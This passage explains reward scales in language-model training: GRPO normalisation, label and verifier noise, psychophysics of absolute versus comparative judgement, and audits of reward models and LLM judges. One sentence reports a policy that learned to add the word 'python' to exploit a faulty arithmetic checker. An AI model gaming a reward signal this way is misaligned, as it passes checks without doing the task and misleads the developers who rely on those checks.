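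Dividing by the standard deviation removes the unit, but it also changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and seven answers out of eight are correct. Before the division, the wrong answer has an advantage of −0.875 and each correct one has 0.125. The standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples these advantages. In a group that splits four to four, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. GRPO therefore shifts weight towards questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls this a difficulty bias, because evenly split questions carry the most information.

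Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), does not divide by the standard deviation. It removes the prompt shift but keeps the unit, and its advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a third treatment of the standard deviation, in which DAPO discards any group where it is zero. For example, subtracting the mean reduces every score to zero in a group of eight correct answers or eight wrong ones, so neither group provides anything to learn from.

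*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that dividing the scores by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as leaving the scores alone and multiplying the drift penalty's weight, β, by σ. Prompts whose scores lie close together therefore get a weaker penalty, and the exponential formula for the best policy no longer holds.

### What different kinds of grading need

Grading is easiest when comparing two systems that answered the same prompts. Prompt shifts cancel, as in the example of the two classes, but comparing average scores still requires a point to represent the same amount of quality on every prompt. Suppose system A's factual answer scores 1 point more than system B's, and B's poem scores 0.8 points more than A's. A has the higher average. But if a point on poems represents four times as much quality as a point on factual answers, B's lead is worth 3.2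 factual points, and B is better overall. The developer could instead count how often each system wins, which requires only the order within each prompt but doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

If the systems answered different prompts, the level of the scores also matters. In each of 20 trials, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned five language models to four different mixes of prompts. They ranked the models by average reward score and compared this ranking with the one based on the full set of prompts. The two rankings differed in 0 to 12 of the 20 trials, depending on the reward model.

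Pooled selection needs score levels that are comparable across prompts, but it doesn't need a unit. If all the scores are positive, taking their square roots would leave the top 30% the same, and so would adding 10 to every score. Adding different amounts for different prompts could change the top 30%.

A pass mark also requires a score known to correspond to the lowest acceptable quality on every prompt. Adding 10 to every score without moving the pass mark would let weak answers through. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of a dataset. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but in a related dataset they kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models. The answers in the related dataset came from different sources and may have been better, but one can't tell from the scores alone.

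Tracking progress over time requires a fixed scale. If the developer replaces the reward model between monthly tests, scores on the same prompts may not be comparable, since the new model may have different levels and a different unit. In an iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* keeps training the reward model as the policy improves. This doesn't disrupt training, which compares each answer only with others scored by the same version. But a rise in the average score from one round to the next could come from the policy, the reward model or both.

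| Job | Order | Unit | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling pairs for DPO | Within each prompt | No | No |
| Best-of-n | Top output for each prompt | No | No |
| Policy gradient without a drift penalty | Within each prompt | Affects the size of updates and each prompt's influence | No, but shifts add noise without a baseline |
| KL-regularised training | Within each prompt | Common to all prompts and matched to β | No |
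| GRPO | Within each prompt, with relative spacing | No | No |
| Pooled selection of training data | Across prompts | No | Comparable across prompts |
| Win rate of two systems on the same prompts | Within each prompt | No | No |
| Average scores of two systems on the same prompts | Within each prompt | Common to all prompts | No |
| Average scores of systems on different prompts | Across prompts | Common to all prompts | Comparable across prompts |
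| Pass mark | Across prompts | No | Fixed point |
| Tracking average scores on the same prompts | Within each prompt, across dates | Common to all prompts and stable | Stable |
| Stating how good a system's answers are on average | Across prompts | Common to all prompts | Fixed point |

Grading usually needs score levels that are comparable across prompts and training usually doesn't, but there are exceptions. A win rate on shared prompts grades systems using only what DPO needs, which is the order of two responses to the same prompt. Filtering a training set across prompts does need comparable levels, even though it is a step in training.

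Developers have good reason to filter this way. If they keep the best answer to every prompt, they keep a wrong answer whenever the policy can't solve a problem and all 32 of its answers are wrong. Pooled selection could drop that prompt and keep several answers to a prompt that the policy handles well.

### Errors that average out

Training also tolerates random errors better than a single grade does. Suppose labels for preference pairs are correct except that a random share e of them are flipped. Write the correct label as s, which is +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. The expected value of the recorded label is

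(1 − e) · s + e · (−s) = (1 − 2e) · s

Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the signal to 0.4 of its original strength but doesn't change its direction. The signal vanishes at 50% and reverses beyond that. Averaging reduces noise in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so making up for the weaker signal at 30% takes about six times as many examples.

A single label is wrong 30% of the time in this case, but the majority of 101 independent labels for the same pair would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Nobody collects that many labels for one pair, but training has a similar effect because thousands of different pairs all help set the same parameters, including those that determine how much the reward model subtracts for a factual error.

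The same reasoning applies to verifiers, programs or models that check whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the expected verdict as

E[verdict] = FP + J · (true correctness), where J = 1 − FP − FN

A verifier's average score for an answer is FP + J × correctness, where FP is the share of wrong answers it accepts, FN is the share of correct answers it rejects, J is 1 − FP − FN, and correctness is 1 or 0. If both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant FP and leaves a signal proportional to J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculated that the policy should improve when J is positive, stay the same when it is zero and get worse when it is negative. They then trained a language model to write Python code with artificial errors in the checks,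 and its accuracy changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

Models differ in how many wrong rewards they can tolerate. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B learned mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The calculation gives the average direction of learning and doesn't guarantee that a particular model will improve.

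Random errors can also lower the final result when training includes a drift penalty, because training weighs the penalty against the score gaps. If errors shrink every gap to 0.4 of its size while the penalty's weight, β, stays the same, the best policy stays closer to the reference policy, and longer training won't change that.

When a verifier grades a single answer, its error isn't averaged out by its grades for other answers. If it makes random errors 30% of the time, it will wrongly pass or fail three answers in ten, however many it checks. Averaging several judges' ratings of the same answer makes the grade more reliable. For HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated a single rater's reliability at 0.62 by one method, where 1 would mean no rater error. Averaging three such raters would raise it to 0.83.

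Averaging over many answers gives a precise pass rate for a system, but that rate can still be wrong. If 30% of grades are wrong at random, a system that is right 90% of the time gets a measured pass rate of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 66%, and a system that is right 10% of the time gets 34%. The better system still scores higher, but both pass rates are far off, and grading more answers would not correct them. A developer can recover the true rates by subtracting FP (here 0.3) and dividing by J (here 0.4), but this requires knowing the error rates, for example from grading a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

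Flipped labels distort the scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model too. If raters would choose one answer 95% of the time, randomly flipping 30% of the labels reduces that to 68%, and the fitted gap between the two answers' scores falls from 2.94 to 0.75. A gap of 1 falls to 0.37. The answers keep their order, but the larger gap is now only twice the smaller one instead of almost three times. If labels are noisier for some kinds of prompt than for others, a one-point gap will also represent a stronger preference for some kinds than for others.

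### Errors that don't average out

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the prompt or the output, so more data doesn't remove them. If raters always prefer the longer of two answers, a reward model trained on a million of their comparisons will still favour length. The policy can also learn to produce the feature during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

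An error that depends only on the prompt can distort grades without affecting training. If a scorer takes 4 points off every answer about tax, GRPO removes the error completely when it subtracts the group's average. Any other method that only compares answers to the same prompt also removes it. A pass mark doesn't correct for the error, so good answers about tax will keep failing.

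## Laboratory experiments on absolute and comparative judgement

The labels that train a reward model usually come from people, so it matters how well people can grade. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this task since the 1950s. In an absolute identification experiment, a person judges one item at a time from a set whose items differ in a single respect, such as tones of different pitch. Each item has a number, usually its place in the order from lowest to highest, and the person must name it. In a discrimination experiment, the person gets two items and says which is higher. Naming a tone's number resembles giving a pointwise score, and comparing two tones resembles a pairwise judgement. The experimenter always knows the right answer, unlike someone who studies ratings of essays or chatbot answers.

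### How many tones people can name

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected the early results. In one study, Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 hertz, asked listeners to identify each one by number, and told them the correct number after each answer. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. With five or more they often made mistakes, and with fourteen they made many.

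Psychologists measure performance on this task in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, so two bits distinguish four alternatives and three bits distinguish eight. A listener who named fourteen tones perfectly would transmit 3.8 bits per tone. As more tones were added to the set, Pollack's listeners levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is equivalent to naming about six tones without error.

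Other senses have similar limits, as these results from Miller's review show.

| What people judged | Items in the set | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 2 to 14 tones | 2.5 | 6 |
| Loudness | 4 to 20 levels, from 15 to 110 decibels | 2.3 | 5 |
| Saltiness of water | 3 to 17 concentrations | 1.9 | 4 |
| Position between two marks | 5 to 50 positions | 3.25 | 10 |

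The loudness figures come from the psychologist Garner, who spaced the levels carefully. Across all the attributes in the review, the average was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories. Some musicians with absolute pitch are exceptions and can name 50 or 60 tones, which Miller said he could not explain.

A finer response scale doesn't help observers transmit more information. In the study of positions, some observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the numbers of the positions that might appear. Both groups transmitted about the same amount. A rater who grades essays out of 100 may likewise give no more information than one who grades them out of 10. Miller noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because they suspected that finer ones would add little. He thought Pollack's results supported this, at least for pitch.

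### Naming tones and telling them apart

People do much better when they can compare. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2010), in *Multidimensional Scaling Methods for Absolute Identification Data*, put the smallest difference in length that people can reliably notice at about 2%. The lines in their experiment ranged from 15 to 298 pixels, which leaves room for about 150 steps of 2%. Earlier experiments had found that people could name at most five to eight line lengths (2.4 to 3 bits).

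Spreading the items in naming experiments further apart helps very little. Pollack could change the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 with hardly any effect on the information transmitted. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes a later experiment in which doubling the frequency step between neighbouring tones, from 3.7% to 7.6%, had almost no effect on performance.

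The size of the set matters much more. A person who can name five high tones in one set and five low tones in another can't name all ten in a combined set. People also name two neighbouring items almost perfectly when those are the only two in the set, but often confuse them in a larger set. Their hearing is the same in both cases, so the difficulty seems to lie in attaching the right number to what they hear.

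Chatbot answers should be easier to identify than tones that vary in only one respect, because answers vary in many respects at once. People can recognise hundreds of faces, for example. In Miller's review, observers could name about 24 positions of a dot in a square, compared with about 10 on a line. In the most elaborate study, tones varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated each separately. They transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 tones. But that is only 1.2 bits per rating, so each attribute contributed less than it would have on its own. A single overall grade also discards much of this information, because it places every answer on one scale from bad to good.

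### Answers that depend on what came before

Even when people seem to judge a single item, earlier items influence their answer. A listener who hears a quiet tone and then a medium one tends to give the medium tone too low a number, which psychologists call assimilation. The tone before the quiet one has a smaller effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart, Brown and Chater knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for strong effects of this kind and failed to find them.

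The effects also appear when there are only two possible answers. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, found strong sequence effects when people sorted simple stimuli into categories. In a related experiment, low tones belonged to one category and high tones to the other, so remembering a single boundary would have made the task easy. But people were accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one was enough to determine its category, for example when it was lower than a tone they had just learned was in the low category. Grading answers as acceptable or unacceptable is a similar task, though with much richer material.

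Ratings depend on the wider set of items as well as the last one or two. According to Harry Helson's theory of adaptation level, people judge an item against a neutral point that moves towards an average of what they have recently encountered. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, a rating is a compromise between an item's position in the range and its rank in the set. Suppose a rater sees five essays whose true quality is 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100. The essay at 50 is 37.5% of the way up the range and outranks three of the other four, or 75%. If range and rank count equally, it gets about 5.6 out of 10. If the other essays were at 20, 80, 90 and 100 instead, the range would be the same, but the essay at 50 would outrank only one of them and get about 3.1.

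This can create the problem of prompt levels before anyone trains a reward model. If a rater grades a batch of very bad answers about tax and then a batch of good answers about cooking, the best answer in each batch may get a similar grade. The ratings would order the answers within each batch correctly but understate the difference between the batches.

### Is all judgement relative?

Some psychologists think these effects distort a judgement that is basically absolute, while others think people have no internal scale to distort. In 1984, Donald Laming proposed that people compare each item with the one before and can only tell whether it is much less, less, equal, more or much more. With only five possible verdicts, a person can't transmit much information, however far apart the items are.

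Stewart and colleagues turned a related idea into a detailed model. Suppose there are ten tones, numbered 1 to 10, each higher than the last by the same ratio. A listener has just heard tone 9 and then tone 4, and has learned the correct number of each. The next tone is number 8. The model describes the listener's answer in five steps.

1. The listener perceives the change from the previous tone, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, multiplied by a constant. Because the tones are evenly spaced, this corresponds to a rise of 4 steps.
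2. Traces of earlier changes mix with the new one. The previous change was a fall of 5 steps. If a tenth of it leaks in, the rise feels like 3.5 steps.
3. The listener adds the perceived change to the previous correct number, which gives 4 + 3.5 = 7.5.
4. Random error enters as the listener converts this estimate into an answer. The tone clearly went up, so only the numbers 5 to 10 are possible. The error is proportional to how many answers remain, which here is six. It would be smaller if the previous tone had been number 6, because only four answers would remain.
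5. The listener gives the number whose category contains the result, in this case probably 7 or 8.

In symbols, the result before the last step is

R = F + D/λ + mZ

where F is the previous correct number, D is the perceived change including the leak, λ is the perceived size of one step, m is the number of remaining answers and Z is random error.

The leak accounts for both sequence effects. Let S₀ be the number of the current tone, S₁ the one before it and S₂ the one before that. If the listener judges the size of a step correctly, a share a of the previous change leaks in, and one ignores the random error, then

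R = S₁ + (S₀ − S₁) + a(S₁ − S₂) = S₀ + aS₁ − aS₂

A higher previous tone raises the answer (assimilation), and a higher tone before that lowers it (contrast). The model also explains why people name the lowest and highest tones more accurately than those in the middle. Near the ends, fewer answers usually remain and mistakes can go in only one direction. But the model underestimates how well people separate the tones at the ends, and it doesn't predict how long they take to answer.

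An experiment with two kinds of sound supports the relative view. People identified eight loudness levels, and each sound was either a pure tone or a hiss. When the kind of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound influenced the answer less, and people became less accurate. This is what one would expect if they were comparing each sound with the last and the change made the comparison harder. If the previous sound's influence were only a bias in an absolute judgement, weakening it should have made people more accurate.

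Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, argues that Stewart, Brown and Chater's model still lets people judge the size of a difference absolutely. Laming had four observers each identify ten loudness levels 3,000 times without feedback. When a level was repeated, the two answers correlated at between 0.52 and 0.74, depending on the observer. An observer who had called a tone 7 when it was 6 would tend to call it 7 again. After a large change in loudness, the correlation was much lower and sometimes negative. Laming concludes that people can tell whether a sound is louder, softer or about the same, but become less sure how much it has changed as the difference grows. Thurstone's law attributes variation in judgements to how each item appears to the observer, while Laming attributes it to a reference point that shifts from trial to trial.

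The answers aren't arbitrary, even though the previous trial influences them. For one of Laming's observers, the loudness of the current tone accounted for 86% of the variation in the answers, and adding the previous tone and answer raised this to 88%. Relative judgements can still produce a reasonably good scale if each item follows another on the same dimension. Laming thinks the theory also applies to medical screening and exam marking, where the material is more varied.

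### The case for a lasting scale

Other evidence suggests that people do keep some kind of scale in memory. In one series of experiments, researchers changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next. People's judgements leaned towards the numbers that had been right the day before, so people must have remembered something about the actual loudness. Stewart, Brown and Chater accept that such memories may exist, but think they are either too vague to support identification or not used.

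Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) raised another objection in *Is absolute identification always relative?* People in their data were more accurate after a large jump between items, and the relative judgement model could reproduce this only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement if one estimates its parameters from individual trials, although it underestimates the size.

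On the relative account, people name lengths by judging differences, so they should also be good at naming the differences. Laming discusses a study that tested this with eight line lengths. When the same line appeared twice in a row, people named its length correctly 65% of the time. When they had to name the difference between successive lines instead, they were right only 35% of the time after a repeat. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (2016) presents experiments as evidence against the relative account. Laming replies that the two sets of results aren't comparable, and that even if they were, they would count only against a model in which people judge differences precisely.

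Brown, Marley and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification*, combined the two views. Their model uses a short-term context of recent items and a longer-term context of the whole set, and it predicts response times as well as answers. Even a relative account may need some lasting knowledge. Stewart and Matthews, in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, accept that when items are unevenly spaced, people have to remember how the categories are arranged, because the same difference in magnitude can span one category in one part of the range and two in another. They argue that people can remember this arrangement without linking each magnitude directly to a label.

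The disagreement matters for grading because a rater could improve a lasting scale. For decades, practice did not seem to help. In a 1977 study, people with a financial incentive practised with just six stimuli for 12,000 trials and improved by only 8.5%. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky practised with tones in a soundproof booth for days and hardly improved.

Later experiments with lines gave different results. In 2004, Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues had three people practise naming 30 line lengths. Their average accuracy rose from 42% to 70% and was still rising at the end. Two of the three were also co-authors, so Dodds, Donkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve new participants in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (2009). Over ten sessions, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the group that got two attempts at each line and by 19 points in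 the group that got one.

These people might have been measuring the lines against the edge of the screen, so Dodds and colleagues moved the task to a dark room, covered the monitor's edges and replaced each line with two dots. Accuracy still rose by 15 points, but learning was about a third slower. In a larger series with 58 people, which Dodds and colleagues summarised the following year, the best participant learned to name the equivalent of 17.5 of 36 items after about ten hours, and 22 people exceeded nine items. The researchers also checked whether people perceived the lines as differing in more than one way, which could explain the improvement. Similarity ratings fitted a single dimension, although the researchers couldn't rule out a second.

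The limit on absolute judgement is therefore not fixed. But people in these experiments were told the correct number after nearly every mistake, thousands of times. A person who rates chatbot answers rarely gets that kind of training, because nobody has a list of correct grades.

### When comparison misleads

People can tell more items apart by comparing them than by naming them, but their comparisons don't necessarily measure quality better. Preferences between pairs may not even fit on a scale, because they can be circular. Suppose answer A has no errors, B has one and C has two, but B is easier to read than A, and C is easier to read than B. A rater who ignores a difference of one error will prefer B to A and C to B, but may notice a difference of two errors and prefer A to C. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that some people choose between gambles this way. They took the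 larger prize when the chances of winning were nearly the same, but the better chance when the difference was large.

No set of scores can reproduce such a circle. If the rater makes these three choices every time, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when A, B and C have equal scores, and it then predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning each comparison. Grades for single answers can't form a circle, because numbers always have an order. A rater who grades the answers one at a time has to decide how much errors matter compared with readability, though the resulting order may still be wrong.

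Comparison can also change what people care about. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to spend $10 to $50 on a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one, but those who saw only the smaller one offered more than those who saw only the larger one. The difference between the two groups that saw a single dictionary could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the overall reversal was very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

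Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate on their own. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easier to judge. Hsee then predicted the direction of a reversal in a study in which 112 students, acting as employers, said what salary they would offer a programmer who would use a language called KY. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average offers.

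| | 70 KY programs written, grade average 3.0 | 10 KY programs written, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw one candidate said they had a fairly clear idea how good the grades were, but little idea how much experience the number of programs represented. If the job depends on experience with KY, comparing the candidates probably led to better offers.

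In another experiment, people played a homeowner settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each $500. When they saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated one at a time, 71% rated the second as more acceptable. Comparing the settlements drew attention to the extra $100, while people who saw only one mainly noticed whether it was equal. A homeowner lives with only one settlement, so the separate ratings may better predict how content they would be.

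Chatbot users also usually see one answer at a time. A rater who compares a list of eight travel tips with a list of twelve may prefer the longer one because the difference is obvious. A user who saw only the eight tips might be just as satisfied, and the preference label would then record a difference that the user wouldn't consider. But comparison can also reveal important problems that are hard to see in a single answer. If two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, the rater can see that at least one may be wrong, whereas a user who saw only the wrong one might accept it.

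People who judge one item at a time can do better if they know something about the scale. Hsee and colleagues discuss two business school applicants who scored 590 and 610 on an admissions test. Someone who knows only that higher is better will rate both about the same. Someone who knows that the average is 600 will think one applicant good and the other bad, but if the average is 500, both will look good. Knowing the lowest and highest possible scores helps people make finer distinctions, and the 20-point gap looks larger on a scale from 550 to 650 than on one from 400 to 800. Anchors could similarly help someone rating chatbot answers, but the choice of anchors would also affect how large the differences seem.

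### From raters to reward models

These experiments help explain why developers usually collect preferences instead of grades. When developers do collect grades, the order in which raters see the answers matters, because an unusually good answer can distort the grade of the next one. If the order is random, these errors are spread across topics and mostly average out over a large dataset. If raters work through one topic at a time, the errors can shift the grades for a whole topic.

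Tones and lines are also an extreme case, because a tone is a 6 only by its place in the set. Some answers can be judged against a fixed criterion. A rater who knows that the capital of Peru is Lima can mark "Quito" wrong without remembering the previous answer. The laboratory limits probably apply more strongly to qualities such as style or helpfulness, which have no such criterion.

A trained reward model normally doesn't show the sequence effects that people do, because it scores each prompt and output separately, with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier scores. It can also return thousands of different values. The experiments therefore explain weaknesses in the training data, but they don't prove that a reward model trained on that data must grade badly. A model trained on many people's ratings, collected in random order, could even use its scale more consistently than any of the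 raters.

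## Audits of text reward models and model judges

A reward model with fixed parameters always gives the same answer the same score, but that score can still be wrong. Researchers therefore check scores against labels they trust. The standard tests compare only answers to the same prompt, so they can't show whether the scores would work as grades.

### What the standard tests measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In the programming tasks, for example, the chosen answer is correct code and the rejected one has a bug. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets a point if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing would score 50%.

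The test collects a pointwise score for every answer but uses only the order within each pair. Correct code is correct whatever it is compared with, so the data would also allow a stricter test of whether correct programs tend to score above buggy programs written for other tasks. Lambert and colleagues published the individual scores, so anyone can run this test, but the result doesn't count towards a model's accuracy.

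*RewardBench 2* (2025) is harder, since the model must find the one correct answer among four and guessing is right only 25% of the time. Its Ties section also tests the size of the gaps between scores. Each question there has several correct answers, such as "Name a prime number below 10". The model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. But all these gaps are between answers to the same question, so a prompt shift still cancels. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out because its judges pick a single best answer.

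More recent tests keep the same design. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four answers to each task in different styles and wrote prompts that each call for one of them. A request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers suits a casual one. The best accuracy among 24 reward models was 70% when choosing between two answers and 49% when choosing among four. Zhou and Li also rephrased each prompt and checked whether the order of the answers stayed the same, so a model whose scores all rose by 5 points after a rephrasing would count as perfectly consistent.

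Ranking accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores either. *reward-lens* (2026) finds that the scales of two released reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, differ about a hundredfold. The gap between two answers' scores is typically 4 to 10 points for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Both can order answers well, but a pass mark chosen for one would be useless for the other.

### A judge that follows quality but chooses badly

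These tests would miss a scorer that ranks well and grades badly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the reverse problem in a general language model used as a judge. The study used 5,000 prompts from Arena, each with four answers. Three came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them under different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored each answer on its own from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels between 0 and 1.

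Across all 20,000 answers, the correlation between scores and labels was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It fell to 0.27 when Landesberg looked only at differences between answers to the same prompt. Many developers would consider a correlation of 0.47 good enough to start using the judge.

To separate the two, Landesberg split each number into a prompt level and a remainder:

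S_{x,i} = μ_x^S + ε_{x,i}^S

O_{x,i} = μ_x^O + ε_{x,i}^O

S is the judge's score for answer i to prompt x, and O is that answer's reference label. Each μ is the average for the prompt, and each ε is how far the answer lies above or below that average. Differences between prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The remaining 26% and 19% came from differences between answers to the same prompt.

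The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt levels and the correlation within prompts:

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

The weights are 0.77 and 0.22. With 0.27 for r_within, the second term contributes 0.06, so the first must contribute about 0.41, which makes r_between about 0.53. A judge that kept the same prompt levels but ordered the answers to each prompt at random would therefore still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

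Best-of-n depends only on the remainders. To measure how well the judge chose, Landesberg calculated its recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

The judge recovered 21.0% of the gap in average label between choosing answers at random and always choosing the best one. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. If four answers had labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice would average 0.74, and recovering 21% of the gap to 0.90 would raise that to only about 0.78.

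Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

This result is consistent with the proof that same-prompt comparisons don't determine the prompt level, because that proof applies only to scores learned from such comparisons alone. GPT-5 was instructed to grade and could use everything else it had learned. For instance, it might give low scores to all four answers to a difficult question because all four are poor. However, Landesberg points out that topic, length or style can also move the scores and labels for a whole prompt together, so the agreement on prompt levels doesn't prove that the judge grades quality well.

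Landesberg also tried calibrating the scores of five judges with a single curve for all prompts, which mapped scores to labels without changing the order of the scores. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because such a curve can correct the spacing of the scores but can't reorder the answers.

### How much direct comparison helps

The judge might give two answers the same score even when it can detect a difference between them. To test this, Landesberg had GPT-5 directly compare the answers in 7,000 pairs, which it had also scored one at a time.

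| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that ended in a tie | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels when neither was tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery when choosing between two answers | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it scored them separately, although the labels favoured one. When it compared the answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and 78.5% of those choices agreed with the labels. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect. These figures are probably too high, though, because 500 of the pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, and nearly any judge can tell those apart.

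Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared all six pairs. On 100 prompts, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main set that neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the judge. But the results show that comparing is not always better than scoring.

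Breaking ties does not by itself make the scores accurate. Landesberg scored each answer to 500 prompts five times and averaged the scores. This reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts showed the same gap between the two correlations, but its size varied.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
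|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The best judge here tracks overall quality and also chooses fairly well, so model judges don't inevitably choose badly. All five judges are older than today's leading models, which may do better. In this small sample, judges with higher overall correlations recovered more. This pattern doesn't quite hold for the correlation within prompts, which is higher for GPT-4.1-mini than for Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-4.1-mini recovered slightly less.

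The study's main weakness is its reference labels. Landesberg took them from an earlier data release without recalculating or checking them, and acknowledges that they only approximate quality. Random errors in the labels would lower the correlation within prompts more than the correlation between prompt levels, because answers to the same prompt differ less and averaging four labels removes some of the noise. Part of the drop from 0.47 to 0.27 could therefore come from these errors.

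A set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each avoids this difficulty, because each answer is either right or wrong. In this set, 70% of the variation in correctness lies within problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the correlation within problems was 0.30, a much smaller gap, but recovery was still only 30%. When prompt levels vary less, they can't inflate the overall correlation as much, but the judge may choose just as poorly.

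### How the test set changes the verdict

Landesberg's data also include one deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which the main analysis leaves out. Adding these answers raises GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge's scores for the other answers don't change, so it is no better at choosing between answers of similar quality.

The effect can be even larger for a score that measures a single attribute. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, or heads, for attributes such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. They trained the heads to predict ratings of single answers, all converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Another network sets each head's weight in the final score based on the prompt.

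ArmoRM combines grading and ranking. Its heads learn from absolute ratings, but the network that weights their scores learns from pairs, with the Bradley–Terry loss. If only two heads count, and they give an answer 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, the final score is 0.82 when the prompt makes safety four times as important as helpfulness, and 0.58 when the weights are reversed. Each set of weights may be sensible for ranking answers to its own prompt, but the two totals are not grades on a common scale. When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, ArmoRM led its table of open models with 89.0%.

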